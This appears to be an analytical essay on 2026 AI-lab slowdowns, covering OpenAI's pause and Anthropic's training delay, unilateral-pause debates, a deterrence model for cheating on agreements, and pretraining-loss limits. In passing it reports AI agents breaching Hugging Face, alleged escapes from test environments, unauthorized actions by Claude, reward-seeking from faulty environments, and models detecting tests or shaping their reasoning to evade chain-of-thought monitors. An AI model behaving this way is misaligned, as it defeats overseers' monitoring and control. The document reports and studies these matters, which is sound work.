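There was one public sign of the summer slowdown before OpenAI gave details. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that chief executive Sam Altman said in late July that the breach had forced the company to pause training. His remark makes it unlikely that OpenAI invented the pause in August, but it is still the company's own account and does not show which training jobs stopped.

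The scope of the pause is harder to check. OpenAI used phrases such as "certain frontier training" and "a significant number of workloads" without saying how many jobs it had or what share it stopped. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) summarised the news as a pause in frontier training efforts, while Fortune (2026) more accurately wrote that OpenAI had paused some aspects of training. The August statement did not mention any pause in pretraining, so OpenAI could have continued it. It could also have moved the idle chips to other research. Measuring pretraining loss would not have revealed the pause, because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining.

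Outsiders could see that OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, but not when it would otherwise have done so, so they could not tell how long the release was delayed. The same is true of the large training run, which OpenAI held until 28 August. The hold delayed the run by almost four weeks if OpenAI had meant to start it on 1 August, but by three days if the run would not have been ready until 25 August.

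OpenAI reported delays to research. It also reported that monitoring inference, the work of running a model rather than training it, took roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored inference itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company did not say how much of its total computing it monitored. Monitoring would add 10% to the computing power used for all inference if it covered half of that inference, and 2% if it covered a tenth.

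OpenAI may already have better evidence. The Control Room has to track research jobs to stop them, so an outside reviewer could use its records to see which jobs stopped between 20 September and 1 October. Pretraining does not depend on a model producing output in the same way, so the reviewer would need other records for it. OpenAI could also give the reviewer its training schedule before a pause, so that the planned dates would be on record before anyone had a reason to change them.

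OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with Californian and European law, applies mainly to models it has deployed externally. It covers internal models in some cases, when the risk is that they might evade oversight. EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 alleged escapes from test environments and wants a court to order stronger safeguards. The case could make internal records public, but a lawsuit is a slow and uncertain way to verify a pause. Employees can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident, but the company's own Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement.

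### If a rival takes fewer precautions

When OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025, it also wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

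There is a reasonable case for the clause, since blocking a dangerous skill in OpenAI's products may hinder defenders without protecting anyone if attackers can freely download a model with the same skill. But the clause also allows one careless company to lower standards at another. OpenAI must remain "more protective" than its rival, which requires very little when the rival's safeguards barely work. Most of the protection comes from OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk. Outsiders can easily check only whether OpenAI has publicly acknowledged a change.

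Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which had weak safeguards, while OpenAI was completing its work on Astra. This was an early test of the clause, which OpenAI did not invoke in its Astra announcements of August and September. It would have had a poor argument for doing so, because the release of a weaker model does not make Astra's skills freely available. GLM-5.3 had scored far below Astra on ExploitBench, though memorised answers may have widened the gap.

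The clause is from the framework's last published version, dated April 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI was already rewriting that document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company was therefore revising its thresholds just as one of its models reached the highest of them. It is reasonable to update a policy that an accident has shown to be incomplete, but outsiders will need to compare the two versions to see whether OpenAI has tightened or loosened the rules.

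## Anthropic's delayed training run and the arguments over holding back

OpenAI slowed down in the summer of 2026 after its models had broken into another company's systems and it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Anthropic announced a slowdown on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had postponed its next pretraining run from November to January and that no incident had prompted the decision. Some critics called the delay far too short, and others opposed slowing down at all.

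### The November measures

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for AI legislation and describes steps Anthropic has taken before any law requires them. Three of these steps restrain the company's own models.

| Measure | How long it lasts | What continues | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to pretraining the next model | At least six weeks, longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January | Other research | Nothing |
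| Pause in general release of new frontier models | Until the filters that detect misuse improve | Sale of models already on the market | Whether a new model goes on sale |
| Wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training ends | Safety and security work with the new model | Nothing |

Some press reports confused the first two measures. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that Anthropic was holding back a model's public release and that this gave researchers six more weeks. The six-week delay applies to the pretraining of a model that would not have been on sale in November anyway. The release pause applies to other models and has no end date. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported the pause separately.

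Johnson also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Anthropic had allowed wide internal use of Mythos Preview after a 24-hour review.

Along with the delay, Anthropic reassigned staff to safety work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company also set up restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Outsiders can't tell how much safer those fixes made the company without knowing how serious the issues were.

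Parekh notes that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. The condition for ending the November delay was that Anthropic be "satisfied". An earlier slowdown at the company had a firmer condition. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old job.

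The 14-day wait would be especially hard to observe. If one had begun when Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to its staff in February, it would have ended four weeks before the public knew the model existed. An evaluator with staff-level access could check usage records to see whether the wait was kept, but would first have to decide what counts as research "aimed at" improving capabilities. A team that uses the new model to make training more stable could call its work safety research, even though the results would also help the next model.

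### What the extra time is for

Amodei had argued for slowing down in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). People have proposed pausing AI since at least 2023, but he thinks a pause made little sense then because nobody could say what to do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares trying to solve their alignment problems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine and try to correct. Amodei believes that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk.

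This is a good reason to think alignment research gains more from a delay now, but a delay in 2023 might still have been useful. Amodei also wants more time for the public to debate how society should use AI, and legislators could have started that debate three years earlier, however weak the models were.

Two developments persuaded him that investing in safety was no longer enough without also slowing down. Since about the summer of 2026, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. This is called recursive self-improvement, or "full" recursive self-improvement when no human is involved. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's later estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before.

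The other development was the July breach, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his own judgement, and he gives no calculation to support it. He wants every leading developer to act as if the breach had happened to it.

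Amodei wants development to continue because he believes that authoritarian states might otherwise build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. Under his plan, companies would first admit outside evaluators, then democratic governments and industry would agree on limits to the pace of development, and finally the United States would seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the one it could take alone.

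Staff at the leading companies had made a more limited request in July. Their petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. Nolan (2026) describes these in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* as tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary". The petition does not ask anyone to slow down now. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on his blog thezvi, that this allowed people who disagree about how dangerous current AI is to sign it.

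Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, and both companies endorsed the text. Axios reports that OpenAI also helped shape its wording. The petition began with 1,224 signatures and, according to Willison (2026), had 1,324 a few days later. An early tally in Mowshowitz's post, which took staff numbers from LinkedIn, put the share of employees who had signed at 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and its AI division, DeepMind. Support was thus strongest among senior people and at Anthropic. The low percentages are weak evidence of what the other employees thought, since people may not sign for many reasons.

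The petition argues mainly that competition puts each company and country under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to coordinate a slowdown. *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, concludes that companies and countries would need a way to verify that all the others were keeping to an agreement.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the petition was too soft. Mowshowitz quotes him comparing AI to a bridge. Soares argues that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of destroying civilisation, the authorities would close it at once, and the engineers would not issue a statement about better commutes. Mowshowitz partly agrees, but thinks fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded petition.

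### How much time the measures buy

Amodei points out that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks sounds substantial. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect with its own model of AI progress, and Lifland (2026) gives the results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The project uses two milestones: first, AI that matches the best human AI researchers, which would fully automate AI research, and later, AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work.

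| Measure | Assumptions | Median delay in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | Anthropic's other research continues | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait | Kept up throughout the period of rapid, AI-driven progress | About 2 weeks to the earlier milestone and 4 weeks to the later |
| Wait of 60–90 days, which Amodei proposes as law | Starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement | About 2 months to the earlier milestone and 3.5–5 months to the later |

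The training delay has so little effect in the model because staff can keep improving their methods in smaller experiments while the large run is on hold, and the run benefits from those improvements when it starts. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect, because the delay also slows the loop in which each AI model helps to build the next.

All these figures are medians of wide distributions, and they depend on how the model represents AI research. If progress relies more on large new pretraining runs than it does in the model, the six-week delay would gain more time than estimated. The figures for the 60–90 day wait are more likely to be too high, because they rest on assumptions that Lifland calls generous. A real law would probably start later and apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", as Amodei proposes, so a developer could release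 many small improvements without waiting.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a cruder estimate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway progress from the point where nobody can stop it. A 14-day wait for each generation adds up to 84 days, three times the AI Futures Project's figure for its later milestone, partly because Häggström assumes no progress of any kind during the waits. He presents the figure as optimistic but still finds it absurdly small.

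None of these delays comes close to the year or two that Amodei says would make a great difference. Even the legal wait he proposes adds less than half a year in the model. He describes the 14-day delay as a small first step, and Lifland sees some value in it as practice. The delay may also do more for safety than its length suggests, because Anthropic is reassigning more than 100 people. A hundred researchers who spend six weeks on monitoring produce the same work whether the next dangerous capability arrives on time or three days late. But Anthropic could have reassigned them without delaying anything.

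### If rivals keep going

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful competitor. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that safety measures such as heavier monitoring and delays cost money, and that a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, he says, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also thinks AI will have no realistic way of killing everyone for at least three years. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, although Decker says his views are independent of the company.

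Anthropic had accepted part of this argument. The website Live in the Future quotes the company as saying that a single developer's stop "would have limited impact, primarily shifting leadership". The AI Futures Project's estimate for the training delay is consistent with the claim of limited impact. But it weakens the claim about leadership, at least for a delay this small, because a company that falls two or three days behind has not given up its lead. For the same reason, a short delay that lets research continue has little downside and little benefit. A pause long enough to allow years of safety research would put the lead at real risk.

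The blogger Scott Alexander made the best-known case against longer unilateral stops in his essay *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", the view that a developer worried about catastrophe should stop regardless of what its rivals do, and that worried employees should resign. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Alexander's reasoning in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause but thinks it unlikely. Without one, he argues, survival depends on having safety-minded people in the leading companies, and persuading them to leave removes them from where they would matter most. His fallback plan is for the careful companies to build a lead and pause near the end, when the models are most dangerous and most useful to study.

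Mowshowitz calls the first part of this Alexander's strongest point, because nobody knows which future will happen and it makes sense to prepare for both. He disagrees about the effect of quitting. He thinks people who leave and explain why help bring about a worldwide pause, and that a moderate number of such departures may help the fallback plan too.

*Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), by a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the fallback plan itself. Alexander once argued that people should prefer methods that work better for those who are right, such as honest debate, over methods that serve everyone equally well, such as violence. Vitalik replies that racing ahead because "we are the good guys" serves everyone equally well, since every company and country can use the same justification, and if they all do, everyone races. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI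 Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer that his first choice is a mutual pause and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. Alexander accepts that those companies might fail to arrange one.

That last risk seems to me the plan's weak point, because a company would have to give up its lead when that lead is worth most.

 Anthropic's November delay is only a mild test of whether a leader would do so, since it gave up so little.

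In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a version of the unilateral pause that avoids much of the problem. One company stops capability research, defines the pause in its own terms, and moves staff to alignment and products instead of laying them off. If others don't follow, it resumes training. The company risks a limited part of its lead for a chance of starting a wider pause. Irving concedes that the company must decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have really paused, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

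Lifland wants to go further. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then negotiate. If China refused any deal, America should resume as slowly as it could without losing. Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever others do.

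Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei's September plan, according to Parekh, although the heads of several rival AI developers quickly endorsed it. Kahn (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers and are notorious for queues. Kahn replies that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

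### What others lose by waiting

Delay also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, every month of delay means more deaths that could have been prevented. People who defend computer systems must also wait for the help of a stronger model.

The loss from the November measures is small. If the training delay sets capabilities back by two or three days, it delays the medical benefits that depend on them by about as much. The release pause probably causes a greater loss, because it withholds finished models from people who could use them now. Anthropic can reduce that loss by giving vetted defenders early access, as it did with Mythos Preview, but patients and ordinary researchers have no similar programme.

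The objection is much stronger against a pause of several years. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, answers that a society that slows AI too much gets the benefits late, while one that slows it too little may lose everything. She also thinks a society that stopped probably wouldn't stay stopped for very long, because people would not forget about such a valuable technology. Her argument depends on the danger being more than remote. Someone who agrees with Decker that catastrophe is impossible for the next three years would expect stopping now to lose three years of treatments without improving safety.

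Holding back could also cost investors and developers money. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Live in the Future estimates that a six-month pause by all the leading developers would keep them from gaining over $60 billion in annual revenue. Such estimates assume that revenue would have kept growing at its recent rate and that companies could not sell more of their existing models during the pause.

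### Influence and self-interest

Amodei's "Race to the Top" theory of how one company can improve a whole industry gives Anthropic a reason to stay in front. Amodei asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can exert similar pressure. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

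Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points to a footnote in which Amodei says that this method of influencing other developers still works to some extent from behind. If so, influence is a weaker reason to stay ahead. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's own standards far too low, so he doesn't think raising others to them justifies a race that hastens superintelligence.

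At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, partly because it did not want to start a race. He thought the delay had real commercial consequences. It did not prevent the race, which OpenAI started instead. But Anthropic still became a leading developer, so an early delay need not end a company's influence.

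Critics of the Mythos Preview announcement had already suspected that caution is profitable. Anthropic's shares, listed on 19 November, had fallen below the offer price. On the day of Amodei's essay they rose 15.9%, according to ABC News. Other news may have contributed, but investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Live in the Future adds that a coordinated pause would freeze the market while Anthropic led it, with annualised revenue of $47 billion in May.

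Some of Amodei's proposals do not fit this suspicion well. Parekh notes that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not burden small competitors. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. A firm that wanted regulation mainly as protection would ask for the opposite. Besides, the Race to the Top depends on real restraint being profitable. But investors and customers can reward only what they see. If an announcement earns the same reward whether or not the company follows through, a dishonest firm can earn it too.

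After the summer's slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### Antitrust

If stopping alone achieves little, the obvious remedy is for companies to slow down together, but American antitrust law makes this risky. It forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and an agreement to delay better products could count as one. Acting for the sake of safety may not be a sufficient defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was lawful because it protected public safety.

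Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the petition, also named antitrust among the difficulties. The petition addresses this by involving the government from the start. If Congress sets a waiting period, companies that observe it are obeying a law and don't need a private deal.

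A company can also delay its own training without consulting anyone, as Anthropic did. Under Irving's conditional pause, a company would say publicly that it will stay paused only if its rivals join in. That is closer to proposing an agreement, and the company's lawyers would probably want a government agency's opinion first.

### When cheating pays

Suppose that the companies do reach a lawful agreement. Each would still be tempted to continue in secret, because it would be safer if all of them slowed down and richer if only the others did. Let *G* be what a company gains by cheating, *p* the probability that someone detects it, and *L* what the company then loses through fines, lost customers or retaliation. On average, cheating costs *pL*, so restraint holds when

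*G* ≤ *pL*, which is the same as *p* ≥ *G* / *L*

If cheating brings a gain of 10 and getting caught brings a loss of 40, in any unit, the probability of detection must reach 25% for the expected loss to match the gain. At 20%, the expected loss is 8, so cheating is still worthwhile.

The probability of detection needed to deter the company rises with the value of a secret head start. If automated research raised that value to 30, the probability would have to reach 75%. If the value exceeded 40, even certain detection would not deter the company. An agreement that works today could therefore fail as models get better at AI research, unless the penalty grows too.

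The formula assumes that a company caught cheating keeps the gain. If inspectors discover the secret run early enough to take the gain away, cheating pays only when (1 − *p*) × *G* exceeds *pL*, and the probability of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 25% to 20%. False accusations make deterrence harder because honest companies that risk punishment anyway have less to lose by cheating. If they face a 5% chance of being wrongly punished, the probability of detection must reach 30%.

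The model assumes that each company makes one decision in isolation. In practice, companies deal with each other repeatedly, so one that cheats may lose the others' cooperation for years. The model also omits the fear that a rival has already cheated, which may lead a company to cheat even when it would prefer a pause that everyone kept. It also leaves out the harm that a dangerous AI model would do to the public. A company that believed its secret run might cause a catastrophe would have a reason to hold back even if nobody could catch it. Finally, much of the cheating would be ambiguous. Inspectors would argue, for example, about whether a training improvement that a team describes as safety work counts as cheating.

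The loss, *L*, is the hardest quantity to supply because someone has to impose it. For a voluntary promise, usually only customers, employees and the press can do that.

### A pledge that did not last

Anthropic's record shows that a company may face few consequences for breaking a promise. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required stricter protections for more capable models and committed the company to pausing training if its safety measures fell behind. The policy had some effect. Anthropic once held back a new model while staff spent almost a week establishing that it did not need the next level of protection. Amodei called even that short delay painful.

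In February 2026 Anthropic revised the policy and dropped the unconditional pledge. Under the new version, it would consider a delay mainly when it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The company made the familiar argument that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development.

That reasoning may be right, but it applied just as well in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge, and the pledge was supposed to withstand competition. Anthropic published the change itself, so *p* in the formula was 1, and the company still judged the loss worth bearing. Better monitoring alone would not have kept the pledge in place.

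Nine months later Anthropic delayed a training run that its policy did not clearly require it to delay. Evidently, a company can drop a binding promise and still exercise some restraint. But Anthropic describes the November steps as experiments, so they bind it less than the 2023 pledge did. If the January date passes and a competitor has just released a stronger model, Anthropic can start training without breaking its word. A law would make it harder for the company to change course. Short of that, Anthropic could promise several months' public notice before it weakens a safety commitment, which would at least give employees, customers and legislators time to object.

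## The proposal to limit pretraining loss, and other measures of pace

Anthropic said it would end its training delay once it was "satisfied" with its progress, so outsiders cannot judge whether the delay ended too early. A promise that names a quantity and a limit is easier to check. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his own company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees serious problems with using it as a limit.

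### How loss is calculated

A model's loss on a text depends on the probability it gave, at each point, to the token that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens, where *pᵢ* is that probability for token number *i* and ln is the natural logarithm,

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*  and  perplexity = *e*^loss

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the three tokens of a text, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the loss, is 0.77. The perplexity is *e*^0.77, or about 2.15, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

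OpenAI measures loss on some of its own internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) explains that the published curve shows log-perplexity, which is another name for loss. The unit is therefore nats per token, where the nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. In the table, the loss for GPT-3.5 comes from The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), and the losses for the later models come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article. The last two columns are derived from the loss.

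| OpenAI model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

Even these small steps may matter, since OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

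### The case for a limit on loss

Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities to appear at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, where the model gives the right token a probability of about one half. He doesn't know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them. That is the best argument for using loss, because a benchmark measures only the skills somebody thought to test. Benchmarks soon become saturated too, while loss keeps falling as models improve. A developer can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, when the model has not yet learned to act on its own.

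OpenAI could soon reach a limit in that range. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, OpenAI would get from its unreleased model's loss of 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the older rate, it would have taken about a year and a half to reach 0.70 and almost two and a half years to reach 0.68.

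The estimate of the faster rate is based on less than a year of models. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it used a small amount of test text. The company also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the curve may not correct for the change. An uncorrected change could distort the early part of the curve but not the acceleration in 2026.

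Pachocki is less exact about what would let a developer cross a limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. He expects today's methods of checking alignment to get worse as loss falls, and models to get better at noticing that they are being tested. Monitoring would therefore have to improve as it became harder. In a comment on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), the writer Zach Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If the milestone stays vague, each company can decide for itself when it has reached it, as OpenAI can under its Preparedness Framework. The Rupture Brief adds that Pachocki names no outside verifier. Several OpenAI employees told early critics that they were not yet making a specific proposal,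 so the company may intend to fill these gaps.

### What loss leaves out

Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own models show how large those gains can be. The next table lists their loss alongside two measures of general ability: Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's version of it, AECI.

| OpenAI model | Loss | AECI | Epoch AI's index |
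|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, a much more capable model. Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's both rank o3 higher, and Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for the two models don't overlap. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own scale, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

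Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from training after pretraining. A limit on pretraining loss would have had almost no effect on that progress. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws built around the scale of pretraining would miss gains from methods such as reasoning.

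Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that a simple formula could predict benchmark accuracy from the training budget. But the formula assumes a fixed ratio between the amount of training text and the size of the model. A company can rely on that assumption in its own experiments, but an industry limit has to remain effective when developers change their methods, which the limit gives them a reason to do.

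### How a developer could raise its loss

Low loss is normally good, so developers try to reduce it. Under a limit they would want it to look high, and Kaplan thinks they could manage this almost for free. According to 机器之心, he lists several ways:

- Change how training ends. Developers usually finish pretraining with smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters, which brings the loss down. A developer could measure the loss before this step and complete the step later.
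- Train the model partly on some other objective, such as text diffusion, in which a model cleans up a scrambled passage instead of predicting the next token.
- Test the model on text in a format that differs from its training data.

None of these has to weaken the model that reinforcement learning produces. A team wouldn't have to cheat knowingly, because it would have a reason to prefer the higher-loss option when choosing between two reasonable methods. Kaplan argues that a capability index is harder to distort. Customers don't pay for low loss, but they notice a worse product, so a developer that wanted a low index score would have to hurt its sales or lie about its results, which an audit could expose.

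That argument is much weaker for models that are not on sale. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on AECI, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. No customer would notice if the company tested such an internal model with poor tools and reported 180. Internal models also matter most for pacing, since staff use them to build the next ones.

Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, although he agrees that a developer could easily sabotage it. An outside evaluator could stop much of the manipulation by taking a copy of the pretrained model, completing the final step of training and measuring the loss on text the developer had not seen. The evaluator would need very close access to do that, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* does not propose that companies grant it.

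### Would a limit make training riskier?

Kaplan expects that developers who could not improve pretraining would use smaller base models and train them much harder with reinforcement learning. They might also add ordinary next-token prediction to that later stage, where the limit would not apply. He thinks this heavier reliance on later training could be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are the scored tasks a model practices on. If even one rewards the wrong thing, intensive training can teach the model to seek high scores instead of doing what people want. He links some recently reported alignment incidents to faulty environments.

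He also gives results from Anthropic's automated alignment tests of four models that went through later training together. Lower scores mean less misbehaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. Kaplan reads this as a sign that a stronger base model learns the intended behaviour better.

He calls the evidence preliminary, and it is thin. Fable 5.2 was also the model most often aware that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved well. The comparison doesn't quite match his worry either, which is about a small model given far more reinforcement learning than usual. The models compared differed in size but had similar training.

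OpenAI's research suggests that lowering loss makes models harder to monitor, because they can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors with less to read. Kaplan accepts this and says that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request, but he argues that monitors built on stronger base models will also improve. Neither company has shown which effect is larger.

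Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers could spend the time below a limit finding better training methods and then jump well past the limit once they were allowed to cross it. Anthropic's own training delay has the same weakness.

### Why two companies' curves don't compare

The large difference in reported loss between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra gives almost no indication of which model is better. Anthropic reports a loss of 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and OpenAI reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but the models are only three points apart on AECI, at 179.4 and 176.4. Even that gap is uncertain, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in the public one.

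Part of the reason is the tokenizer. Suppose two models predict a line of code equally well, so the negative logarithms of their token probabilities add up to 6 for each model. If one tokenizer splits the line into 8 tokens and the other into 12, the losses per token are 0.75 and 0.50. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a common limit on loss per token would make Anthropic appear closer to the limit. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens easily fixes this.

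The test text is a harder problem, because each company measures loss on its own private code and some code is easier to predict. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan says that the companies' data and units differ and that readers can compare only the shapes of the curves. Both curves fall faster in 2026. Anthropic's fell from 0.279 in early 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026, and to 0.225 for its internal model in November.

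There is no simple way to convert one scale to the other. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found that the relation between a model's losses on different texts depends mainly on its pretraining data and tokenizer, which companies choose differently and keep private. A neutral body could hold a secret text and have every developer's models predict it. That would give comparable numbers, but it would favour developers whose training data resembled the text less, because their models would appear further from the limit.

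Mowshowitz doesn't mind if the numbers can't be compared at first, because he thinks each company's progress on its own scale matters most. That is true for spotting an acceleration, but a common limit would require somebody to decide which point on Anthropic's curve is as dangerous as 0.70 on OpenAI's, and each company would gain if its own limit were set generously.

### How a capability index works

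A capability index tries to put all models on one scale after their training is complete. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines the results of many benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, *C*, and the benchmark's difficulty, *D*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

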